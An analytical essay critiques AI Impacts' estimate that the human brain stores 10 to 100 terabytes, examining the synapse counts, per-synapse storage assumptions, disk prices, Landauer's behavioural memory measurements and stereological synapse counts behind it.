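# AI Impacts' estimate of how much information the human brain stores, and the sources behind it

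## What the page says and how AI Impacts uses it

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, a web page of a few hundred words, says the human brain probably stores between 10 and 100 terabytes of data (AI Impacts, 2015). AI Impacts published the page on 23 July 2015 and last updated it on 9 November 2020. *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021) introduces AI Impacts as a project that documents evidence about the long-term impacts of sophisticated AI, and Grace as the researcher who runs it. The questions AI Impacts lists include what to believe about the timing of AI development and how much notice people should expect of disruptive change.

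AI Impacts uses the brain as a yardstick for hardware. Computers had been getting cheaper for about 75 years when Grace (2015) asked what would happen once big projects could afford as much computation as a brain uses. Grace raised the possibility that something like human-level AI would arrive at that point, if the brain relies on easy algorithms and only hardware was lacking. Dating that point requires the price of a machine that matches a brain. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives separate prices for computing speed, the movement of information inside the machine, and storage. The storage page supplies the amount of storage used to calculate the storage price.

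A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron passes signals to another. Its strength can change with experience, so synapses are the obvious candidate for where the brain stores memories. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely states. A byte is eight bits, enough to distinguish 2^8 = 256 states. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, and a petabyte is 10^15 bytes.

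### The argument for 10 to 100 terabytes

AI Impacts took its figure from a 2012 news article by Forrest Wickman, who reported that most computational neuroscientists put the brain's storage capacity between 10 and 100 terabytes. AI Impacts adopted that as its headline range and best guess. Wickman gave the full spread of guesses as 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes, and AI Impacts quotes that passage in a footnote but doesn't adopt the wider range.

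Wickman also explained how such estimates come about. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and each seems able to make around 1,000 connections. If every synapse stores one byte, the number of bytes is simply the number of synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 1 byte per synapse = 10^14 bytes = 100 terabytes

The result depends heavily on the last factor, one byte per synapse, but AI Impacts gives no reason for it. The calculation also produces a single number, at the top of the range it should explain. An estimate of 10 terabytes would require a tenth as many synapses or only 0.8 bits per synapse. It is unclear from the quoted passage which of these the lower estimates are based on.

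AI Impacts calls the assumptions simplistic, as Wickman did, and lists four ways in which they could fail. A synapse may hold more or less than a byte on average, which could move the total in either direction. Some information may be stored outside synapses, which would raise the total. Some synapses appear to store nothing, which would lower it. Synapses also do not appear to be entirely independent, which would lower it too. Two independent synapses with 256 states each have 256 × 256 = 65,536 joint states, or 16 bits between them. If the second synapse always took the same state as the first, the pair would have only 256 joint states and would hold 8 bits, half of what the estimate assumes. AI Impacts does not estimate the size of any of these four effects or adjust its total for them.

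A reader who commented under the page rejected the comparison with a byte but offered no alternative estimate. The reader argued that a computer can put a byte into any of its 256 states equally well, whereas a synapse tends towards some states more than others. This objection is sound, because a given number of states carries less information when some are likelier than others, so even a synapse with 256 states would average less than 8 bits. The reader added that brains more likely store information in the relations between synapses, and that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, influence how excitable a neuron is. Much of this restates AI Impacts' own caveats, but one example goes beyond them. A synapse might encode only what it needs to keep its own response in check, and then nobody could use it to memorise another digit of pi. The amount of information needed to describe a brain's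 synapses is therefore different from the amount a person can learn and recall, and the one-byte rule can at best estimate the former.

### A second answer from AI Impacts' own synapse count

AI Impacts had its own synapse estimate to use instead of Wickman's round figure of 100 trillion. Its *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, scaled up from the number in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At one byte each, that many synapses would hold 180 to 320 terabytes. AI Impacts reports this recalculated range on the storage page but, two sentences later, goes back to 10 to 100 terabytes as its best guess.

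The two ranges do not overlap. The bottom of the recalculated range is 1.8 times the top of the headline range, and its geometric midpoint, about 240 terabytes, is more than seven times the headline range's midpoint of about 32 terabytes.

AI Impacts' reason for going back is that it could not tell from Wickman's article whether neuroscientists disagree about how much a synapse stores or about how many synapses there are, which made the estimate hard to adjust well. If the neuroscientists all accept one byte per synapse and differ only over the number of synapses, AI Impacts could replace their counts with its own and get 180 to 320 terabytes. If they instead agree on 100 trillion synapses and differ over how much each one stores, 10 to 100 terabytes works out to between 0.1 and 1 byte per synapse, and using AI Impacts' count gives 18 to 320 terabytes.

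Under either assumption, the top of the range rises to 320 terabytes. Uncertainty about which correction to make is a good reason for a wide range, perhaps 18 to 320 terabytes, but a poor reason for making no correction. The headline range would be easier to defend if neuroscientists had reached their figures without counting synapses, because a new count would not affect them. AI Impacts does not argue that they did, and Wickman's explanation, which AI Impacts accepts, suggests the opposite.

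AI Impacts relied on one journalist's sentence about what most neuroscientists tend to think. Neuroscientists may well know more than AI Impacts about the capacity of a synapse, which would make it sensible to defer to them, but a sentence like this can give only a rough idea of their opinion. It is weak support for an upper limit of 100 terabytes, because the explanation attached to it gives two or three times as much when combined with a better synapse count.

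AI Impacts' headline range and its synapse count can both be true only if an average synapse stores between about 0.25 bits (10 terabytes over 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) and 4.4 bits (100 terabytes over 1.8 × 10^14). The headline range is therefore incompatible with the one-byte rule, and measurements of single synapses can test the range.

### What a brain's worth of disk costs

AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* multiplies the headline range of 10 to 100 terabytes by a price of $30 per terabyte and gets $300 to $3,000. Spread over five years of continuous use, or 43,800 hours, that is $0.007 to $0.07 an hour. The price comes from AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015), which uses John C. McCallum's dataset of the cheapest disk drives he could find. That dataset has an entry of about $0.03 per gigabyte for May 2015.

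The price in late 2026 happens to be almost the same. On 27 November, Bendle (2026) reported in *20TB WD Elements external HDD is at its lowest price this year* that a 20-terabyte external drive was selling for $549, about $27.50 per terabyte. The table applies both prices to both ranges and to the widest spread of guesses that Wickman reported.

| Amount stored | Cost at $30/TB (2015) | Per hour | Cost at $27.50/TB (November 2026) | Per hour |
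|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline range, 10–100 TB | $300–$3,000 | $0.007–$0.07 | $275–$2,750 | $0.006–$0.06 |
| Recalculated range, 180–320 TB | $5,400–$9,600 | $0.12–$0.22 | $4,950–$8,800 | $0.11–$0.20 |
| Widest guesses, 1 TB–2.5 PB | $30–$75,000 | $0.0007–$1.71 | $28–$69,000 | $0.0006–$1.57 |

The two prices nearly match, but between them the price fell and then rose steeply. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, went through eight years of receipts for home-server drives and found a low of $11.11 per terabyte in October 2023. At that price, the headline range would have cost about $110 to $1,110. A 20-terabyte drive that Kretzschmar bought for $249.99 in November 2024 was on sale for $549.99 two years later. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, blames the doubling on AI data centres' demand for cheap storage. Prices have risen similarly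 for business buyers. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026, in *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, that a 30-terabyte hard drive had gone from $495 to $1,216 in about a year. Those two prices come from an index by VDURA, a company that sells storage systems. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their output of such drives is sold out through 2027.

In 2015 AI Impacts had already noticed that the price of storage had barely changed since 2011, after decades of falling tenfold roughly every 4.6 years. If the old rate had resumed in 2015, a terabyte would now cost about ten cents.

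All these cost estimates assume slow, cheap disks. AI Impacts distinguishes primary memory, which a computer uses for data it needs often, from secondary memory, which is slower but holds more, and prices only secondary memory. A machine doing a brain's work would presumably need to read its stored data constantly. Enterprise flash drives are much faster than disks. At the Tom's Hardware price of $22,600 for 30 terabytes, they would cost $7,500 to $75,000 for the headline range and $136,000 to $241,000 for the recalculated range. Spread over five years, even the recalculated range comes to no more than $5.50 an hour.

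These amounts are tiny compared with the other costs of a brain-sized machine. AI Impacts put the cost of matching the brain's internal communication at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, and calculated that storage cost between one part in 20 million and one part in 70,000 of that. With the recalculated range, the share rises only to between one part in 1.4 million and one part in 21,000. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* gives a much wider range for computation, from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, and even 2.5 petabytes of disk would cost less than the low end. The choice between the two storage ranges therefore hardly matters for the question AI Impacts was asking, though it matters a good deal to anyone who quotes the headline range as a fact about the brain.

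### The synapse count behind the speed estimates

The communication cost comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer moves information around a network. In the benchmark, a computer builds a large random network of points and links and then searches outwards from a starting point, following every link. AI Impacts chose this measure partly because communication in the brain is easier to quantify than computation. Spikes appear to carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and their information content is fairly easy to work out, but nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations.

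A brain cannot run the benchmark, but AI Impacts treats each synapse as a link and each spike that arrives at it as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

At $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS, the brain's range works out to $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The fastest machine on the benchmark at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS, just above the bottom of that range. The range is wide mostly because estimates of the firing rate vary by a factor of 20, while those of the number of synapses vary by a factor of less than 2. AI Impacts also assumes that the average synapse receives spikes at the same rate as the average neuron fires, which would be wrong if neurons that fire often had unusually many or few synapses.

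AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the TEPS range into FLOPS, or floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second, the usual measure of computing speed. Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared delivered one to two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. If brains have the same ratio, which AI Impacts had not investigated, the TEPS range converts to 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS. AI Impacts states the ratio as 1.7, the mean of the eight machines, but mistakenly divides by 1.9, the median. Dividing by 1.7 would give 1.1 to 37.6 × 10^16, a trivial difference compared with the range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS that other authors have proposed.

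AI Impacts then uses the FLOPS range as one input to the forecast in its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which gives a 30% chance that hardware as capable and as cheap as a human brain already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

The TEPS, FLOPS and timeline estimates therefore depend on the synapse count but not on how much a synapse stores, so an error in the one-byte rule would not change them. AI Impacts uses the storage figure less widely. It calculates the cost of storage from it and repeats the result in *Costs of human-level hardware*, where it warns that the costs can't simply be added together, since a machine bought for its TEPS also provides FLOPS. Because AI Impacts kept the headline range, its own synapse count, which it uses for the speed estimates, does not affect its storage cost.

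### Revisions, and a more thorough study of computation

AI Impacts has not updated most of its pages on this topic for years. It last updated *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) in September 2017, the hardware timeline in May 2020 and *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) in December 2020. The storage page has no note of what changed in November 2020. AI Impacts also keeps a copy of the page on its wiki, dated 21 September 2022. That date most likely reflects a bulk transfer of files, because the files for the storage cost and the TEPS estimate have the same date down to the minute, and the wiki software labels the change an external edit. The list of recent changes for this part of the wiki was empty in November 2026. AI Impacts states on its FLOPS page that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

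Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a far more thorough study than these pages, though it covers computing speed rather than storage. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation and judged it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS would be enough to match the brain. AI Impacts based its storage figure on one journalist's report of what experts think, without consulting any of them or trying a second method.

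Carlsmith estimated operations per second, not storage, but warned that a machine will waste its speed if it cannot hold the information it needs. The study's notes describe a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. That figure is a hundred times the top of the headline range, but it measures what one simulation required, and a program may well use many more bytes to represent a synapse than the synapse itself can store.

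## The news article and estimates from what people remember

AI Impacts took its headline range from Wickman's *How many megabytes of data can the human mind hold?*, an April 2012 article in the Explainer, a column in which the online magazine Slate answered questions about the day's news. The article estimated how much data a brain can hold, after North Korea's state media called the South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak, an "underwit with 2MB of knowledge". The blog The Dish had quoted the article by 28 April in *The Human Mind’s Raw Capacity* (2012). A few days later, another blog, Never Yet Melted, said in *How Many Megabytes of Data Can the Human Brain Contain?* (2012) that Slate had consulted the experts.

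The column ends by thanking three scientists, David Touretzky and Nathan Urban of Carnegie Mellon University and Samuel Wang of Princeton University. Wickman does not attribute any figure to them, and cites no survey or paper for what "most computational neuroscientists" estimate. Three scientists can tell a journalist what kind of estimate is common in their field and whether the calculation behind it is reasonable, but they can't establish what most of their colleagues think or whether those colleagues are all estimating the same quantity.

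It also matters how the colleagues reached their numbers. If a hundred neuroscientists used the column's calculation and the same round figures, their agreement would be hardly better evidence than one neuroscientist's answer, because a mistake in any factor would affect every answer equally.

Wickman does give a hint about why the estimates vary. Neuroscientists, the column reports, aren't sure how many synapses transmit at just one strength and how many at several. A synapse with a single strength is either on or off and conveys one bit, while a synapse with many strengths can store several bits. Applied to the column's 100 trillion synapses, one bit and one byte give:

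10^14 synapses × 1 bit = 10^14 bits = 12.5 terabytes

10^14 synapses × 8 bits = 8 × 10^14 bits = 100 terabytes

Uncertainty about bits per synapse could therefore produce nearly the whole headline range even if everyone agreed on the number of synapses. Wickman doesn't say that the range arose this way, but other authors do assume one bit per synapse. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), a paper on matching machines' abilities to people's, multiplies 10^14 synapses by one bit and warns that some synapses can encode more. If uncertainty about bits per synapse does explain the range, that settles the question that kept AI Impacts from correcting its estimate. AI Impacts' own synapse count, at one bit to one byte per synapse, gives 22.5 to 320 terabytes.

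### Where 2.5 petabytes and 1 terabyte come from

The top of Wickman's wider range matches a figure that Paul Reber, a psychologist at Northwestern University, published two years earlier. In *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010), Reber answered a Scientific American Mind reader who had asked whether there is a physical limit to what the brain can store. He put the capacity at about 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television. Wickman names no source for the number, but it very probably comes from Reber's article.

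Reber started from about one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. That is a hundredth of the number of neurons Wickman used. Adam Hadhazy's *What’s the most we can remember?*, an article for which Reber gave an interview, offers a reason: of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, only about a billion, called pyramidal cells, play a role in long-term memory. A billion neurons with 1,000 connections each make a trillion connections, so the capacity per connection would have to be:

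2.5 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 10^12 connections = 2,500 bytes per connection

The one-byte rule would have given 1 terabyte from the same inputs. Reber reached the larger figure by arguing that neurons combine so that each one helps with many memories at once, and that this increases capacity exponentially. The answer includes no calculation to get from this argument to 2.5 petabytes.

Sharing of this kind does let a network hold more memories than it has neurons, but it can't create extra information. The number of joint states does grow exponentially with the number of connections, but specifying one state takes only one bit per on-off connection. A thousand such connections have 2^1000 joint states, and 1,000 bits are enough to specify any one of them. For a trillion connections to hold 2.5 petabytes, each would need 2^20,000 distinguishable states, unless most of the information were stored outside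 the connections. Even with AI Impacts' much larger synapse count, each synapse would have to hold between 63 and 111 bits. The 2.5-petabyte figure therefore doesn't show how high an estimate using the one-byte rule could plausibly go, and Wickman's "full spectrum of guesses" mixes results from different methods.

Wickman gives no source for the lower end of the range, 1 terabyte, and no earlier publication of the figure has been found. Two calculations give about the same figure. Reber's trillion connections would store exactly 1 terabyte at one byte each. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that early writers on memory capacity derived an upper bound of 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, from the number of synapses in the cortex. Either might be the source, but the only evidence is that the numbers are close.

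### Landauer's measurements

In the interview with Hadhazy, Reber compared the limit on a lifetime's memory to download speed rather than hard-drive space, because experience arrives faster than the memory system can store it. In 1986, Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had estimated how fast people store information in memory, without counting synapses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle explained Landauer's method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) and argued that it was preferable to counting synapses.

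Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and asked how much information gets through. Landauer used a large set of experiments, including some of his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. A few minutes to a few days later, the experimenters tested what these people remembered, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory can help to answer. An intelligent person can guess some answers without having seen the material, so Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who hadn't seen it and used the difference to estimate how much the first group remembered. He then divided this amount by the time spent studying to get a rate, which Merkle reports was very nearly two bits per second whatever the material.

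Turning a test score into bits takes a further assumption. For pictures, Landauer imagined that each one receives a random code some number of bits long, and that errors happen when two pictures share a code. Suppose someone has seen n pictures and each code has b bits. A new picture then matches at least one of the old codes with a probability of about 1 − e^(−n/2^b). If the test shows one old and one new picture, a match forces a guess, and half of all guesses are wrong. The error rate is therefore half the probability of a match, and solving for the length of the code gives:

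b = log2 [ n ÷ −ln(1 − 2 × error rate) ]

People remember pictures well enough to make these codes fairly long. The psychologist Lionel Standing describes a 1967 experiment by Shepard in which people saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then picked the one they had seen from a pair 98% of the time. The formula gives 13.9 bits per picture, or 2.3 bits per second. *Perception and memory for pictures* (1970), by Standing, Conezio and Haber, reports that people who saw 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each recognised more than 90% of them, even up to three days later. At 90%, the formula gives 13.5 bits per picture, or about 1.3 bits per second.

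These rates are close to Landauer's, but two bits per second can't be a fixed property of memory. Standing and colleagues also found that showing each picture for only one second hardly affected performance, which implies a rate several times higher. Training also raises the rate. Nelson Dellis, a US memory champion whom Hadhazy interviewed, can memorise a shuffled pack of cards in under 30 seconds. The order of 52 cards contains about 226 bits, so Dellis takes in more than 7.5 bits per second over that time.

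Two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10^9 bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. Later writers usually quote the round figure of 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi report that Landauer also used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and assigned 30 to 50 bits to each word. They also report that all of Landauer's estimates had the same order of magnitude.

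### Merkle's case against counting hardware

Merkle objected that hardware estimates depend on poor knowledge of the hardware. In 1988, published counts of synapses ran from 10^13 to 10^15, and the number of bits in each was presumed. The brain is also highly redundant, so having many synapses doesn't show that they all contribute to memory. Landauer's method avoids both problems because it uses only what goes into memory and what comes out.

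This is a good reason to distrust the one-byte rule as a measure of what people know, but a weaker reason to treat Landauer's figure as a capacity, as Merkle did. A 10-terabyte disk that received two bits per second for a lifetime would end up holding the same few hundred megabytes as a 1-gigabyte disk. Landauer's experiments don't suggest that anyone's memory was close to full, so they can't show how much more it could have held.

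Merkle also saw a trend towards smaller and better-supported numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann had estimated 10^20 bits, later estimates from synapse counts were around 10^13 to 10^15, and Landauer's was 10^9. But von Neumann counted all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, most of which presumably leave no lasting trace. The three estimates measure different things, so the decline doesn't mean that research was getting closer to the true value.

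Landauer seems to have agreed that the result was not an estimate of capacity. When the journal that had published the original paper ran a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), Landauer titled the reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

### How later researchers changed the estimate

The number of bits Landauer's method gives depends on how hard the test is. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. Each test then paired a picture they had seen with one of three alternatives: an object of a new kind, a different object of the same kind, or the same object in another state or pose. The participants chose correctly 92.5%, 87.6% and 87.2% of the time,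 respectively. The first result requires a code of 13.8 bits per picture (the formula above gives 13.9). Brady and colleagues added two bits for telling apart objects of the same kind and another two for telling apart states of one object, for a total of 17.8 bits.

The memories were the same in all three tests, but the harder comparisons revealed more of their content. An even subtler comparison might have revealed more, so the measured bits are a lower limit. Brady and colleagues point out that the codes work like addresses and carry no information about what a picture looks like, and they say their number is not the true capacity of visual memory. At three seconds per picture, 17.8 bits is 5.9 bits per second. Over a lifetime of 16-hour days, that would come to about a gigabyte, ignoring forgetting.

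The estimate also depends on the number of pictures. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (2017) applies Landauer's model to four- and six-year-olds, and Mollica and Piantadosi quote the result for them as 10.43 bits. The children saw far fewer pictures than the adults had. In the formula, halving the number of pictures shortens the code by one bit even when the score stays the same, so much of the gap between children and adults may come from the design of the experiments.

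Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information a learner needs to pick out English from the possible alternatives. Their best guess for an adult is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million bits. Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits, based on 40,000 words with 300 dimensions of meaning each and one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take 400,000 bits and syntax only about 700. If a president had 2 megabytes of knowledge, English would take up about three quarters of it.

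Westbury (2015) recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer put a person's knowledge of words at 4 × 10^8 bits, or 50 megabytes. That is more than 30 times Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for language as a whole, yet Westbury found it implausibly low. Estimates from behaviour avoid assumptions about synapses, but their assumptions about how to encode knowledge can change the answer just as much.

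### Why the two answers can differ by a factor of 100,000

The headline range is 8 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^14 bits, which is 80,000 to 800,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, Landauer's total is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. An error in the synapse count couldn't explain a gap that large. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The headline range is an estimate of how much the brain's synapses could physically hold, while Landauer estimated how much learned information people show when tested.

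Part of the gap must be memory that the tests missed. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and Brady and colleagues show that even a picture test can miss detail. To that extent, Landauer's figure underestimates what people retain.

If the brain stores memories redundantly, spreading each one over thousands of synapses to protect it from damage and noise, those synapses hold far less separate information than the one-byte rule assumes. The headline range would then be too high as an estimate of usable storage.

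The brain may also have far more capacity than a person can fill in a lifetime, in which case both figures could be right. At two bits per second, day and night, filling 10 terabytes would take about 1.3 million years. Wickman thought it very difficult to determine how much of the brain's storage is in use, because some parts of the brain serve many memories at once and memories decay or disappear.

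Landauer wanted the estimate partly for the same purpose as AI Impacts. In a passage that Merkle quotes, he includes how much a robot would need to know to match a person among the questions the estimate might help answer. A few hundred megabytes of learned information might be enough for a machine that only has to pass the tests Landauer's subjects took. A machine that copied the state of every synapse would need storage on the scale of the hardware estimates, even if most of what it copied never affected anything a person says or does.

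## How many synapses the brain has

AI Impacts' count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, which it uses for both the recalculated range and the TEPS estimate, starts from the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. AI Impacts calculated it in two steps:

20 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses per neuron = 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex

1.4 × 10^14 × 1.3 to 2.3 = 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses in the whole brain

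Both numbers in the first step come from one sentence in "Do we have brain to spare?", a 2005 article by the neurologist David Drachman, who credits them to "stereologic studies". AI Impacts says it had not investigated those studies and had not seen most of Drachman's article. It compared the result with a list of published figures compiled by Eric Chudler. The lowest figure on the list is 60 trillion synapses in the cerebral cortex, from a 1998 book by G. M. Shepherd, and the highest is 240 trillion, from a 1999 book by C. Koch. The list also includes a figure of 150 trillion from Pakkenberg and colleagues.

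The agreement is partly circular, because Drachman's figure also comes from the work of Pakkenberg and colleagues, according to *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements. The middle figure on Chudler's list is therefore the one AI Impacts started from, and the other two differ by a factor of four.

### Counting synapses from samples

A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across and visible only under an electron microscope, so nobody can count every synapse in a cortex. Researchers instead estimate the total from thin slices, using methods called stereology. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) reviewed stereological studies of the ageing brain and put the number of synapses in the neocortex at about 150 trillion. That figure probably comes from *Total regional and global number of synapses in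 the human brain neocortex* (Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues, 2001), which reported a direct count in the brains of five young men.

Tang and colleagues needed a volume and a density. They chose one hemisphere of each brain at random, divided its neocortex into four regions and estimated the volume of each by point counting. In this method, researchers lay a grid of points over evenly spaced slices and count the points that land on the region:

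volume = distance between slices × area per grid point × number of points on the region

To measure the density, they stained small blocks of tissue and used the disector, a method that compares two neighbouring ultrathin sections. The researcher counts a synapse only if it appears in the first section and not in the second. A large synapse extends through more sections than a small one, but it ends only once, so the rule doesn't overcount large synapses. Dividing the count by the volume of tissue examined gives the density, and multiplying the density by the volume of the region gives the total number of synapses.

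Tang and colleagues found an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. They attributed 66% of the variance to the imprecision of their own sampling, which leaves a standard deviation between people of about 10%. They also checked whether synapses had decayed before the tissue was preserved. In the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs, synapse density was 3.9% lower after a two-day delay, but the difference was not statistically significant.

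Tang and colleagues did not count the synapses on individual neurons. The figure of 7,000 is therefore most likely total synapses divided by total neurons, and it shouldn't be combined with a different neuron count. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a recent review, puts the number of human cortical neurons at 12 to 16 billion, not 20 billion. Multiplying 16 billion by 7,000 gives only 1.1 × 10^14 synapses, but a lower neuron count doesn't change the total number of synapses. It raises the average to about 10,000 per neuron.

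*On human nanoscale synaptome*, another attempt to estimate storage, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons. That is correct if the average includes both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives. Halving would be wrong with the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron if that figure comes from a total in which each synapse is counted once.

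### A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex

The largest newer count covers a tiny piece of one brain. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, studied tissue that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman's temporal lobe to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut it into 5,019 sections about 34 nanometres thick, photographed each with an electron microscope and trained software to find the synapses. The images take up 1.4 petabytes because of the microscope's resolution, so their size doesn't measure how much the tissue could store.

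The software found 149,871,669 synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory synapses and had also marked some that weren't there. After correcting for these errors and for synapses labelled as the wrong type, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that there were 102.5 million excitatory and 50.3 million inhibitory synapses, together about 146 million per cubic millimetre.

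To turn this density into a total, one needs the volume of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and nearly all the synapses. Neuron counts give a rough value. The fragment had about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, roughly a third fewer than earlier light microscopy had found in human temporal cortex, so the earlier figure was about 24,000. At that density, 12 to 16 billion neurons would fill 500 to 670 cubic centimetres:

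146 million synapses per mm³ × 500 to 670 cm³ = 0.7 to 1.0 × 10^14 synapses

This is only about half of Tang and colleagues' total. One reason may be that the fragment extends into the white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the cortex, which has few synapses and lowers the average. Counting synapses per neuron largely avoids this problem, because white matter also has few neurons. The fragment contained 16,087 neurons, with about 9,500 synapses for each. At that rate, 12 to 16 billion neurons would have 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. But if this patch of cortex had unusually few neurons, that estimate is too high.

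One fragment, about one part in 600,000 of the cortex, isn't enough to settle how many synapses the brain has. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or of the drugs used to treat it. They also note that nobody yet knows how much cortical circuits differ between people at this scale.

An older paper, *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), reports 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in the third layer of adults' frontal cortex, more than seven times the density in the fragment. That density would give 5.5 to 7.4 × 10^14 synapses across the whole grey matter. The third layer is one of the densest, which explains some of the difference. The 1979 study also counted profiles, the outlines of synapses in a section. One synapse can leave a profile in several sections, so converting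 profiles to synapses requires an assumption about the size of synapses. The disector avoids that assumption.

Drachman's article gives a similar density, about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre, and a total of 150 trillion. The two figures are incompatible, because 150 trillion synapses at that density would fit into 150 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the grey matter.

Research since then has continued region by region, without a new total for the whole brain. *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* (2025) applies the disector to the top layer of the temporal cortex in four patients. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (2025), a review, lists electron-microscope studies of the entorhinal, cingulate, temporal and primary cortical areas. Such densities can't replace a total. *Total Number Is Important*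 gives the example of a part of the thalamus in which stereologists found 40% fewer neurons in people with schizophrenia. Many earlier studies had found no change in density, but had ignored the possibility that the volume had changed.

### From the neocortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts knew of no convincing figures for synapse density outside the cortex, so it scaled up from the cortex by volume and by energy use. For volume, it used figures from Dunbar, who cites anatomical measurements from 1981. The neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, or 80%, which gives a scaling factor of about 1.25. AI Impacts used 1.3 in its calculation. For energy, it used Lennie's 2003 estimate that the neocortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy consumption, which gives a factor of 2.3.

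The volume of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres must include white matter, since the neurons would fill only 500 to 670 cubic centimetres. Including white matter makes the factor too low. If the remaining 245 cubic centimetres of the brain were all as rich in synapses as cortical grey matter, the factor would be 1.4 to 1.5. Some of that remainder is also white matter, so 1.5 is a generous upper limit.

The energy factor is much harder to defend. It implies 1.8 × 10^14 synapses in those 245 cubic centimetres, or about 740 million per cubic millimetre. That is five times the density in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' fragment and more than twice the average from Tang and colleagues' total. Energy use also depends on how often neurons fire, so a region can use more energy without having more synapses.

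Direct counts from the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons, also suggest a smaller factor. Nearly all of the neurons there are granule cells, which receive only a few synapses each. Even 70 billion granule cells with five synapses each would add only 0.35 trillion synapses. Many more synapses lie where the granule cells' fibres meet Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex.

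Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, reconstructed five human Purkinje cells and measured how densely spines cover their branches. From this they extrapolated that one cell may receive 500,000 to 1 million inputs. AI Impacts' page, following Chudler, gives a maximum of 200,000. The number of Purkinje cells is also uncertain. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 15.4 million in twelve brains, while Andersen and Korbo (1993), in *Purkinje cell number and size, comparison of human and rat cerebella*, found 30.5 million in five. Together these give:

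15.4 to 30.5 million cells × 500,000 to 1 million synapses = 0.8 to 3.1 × 10^13 synapses

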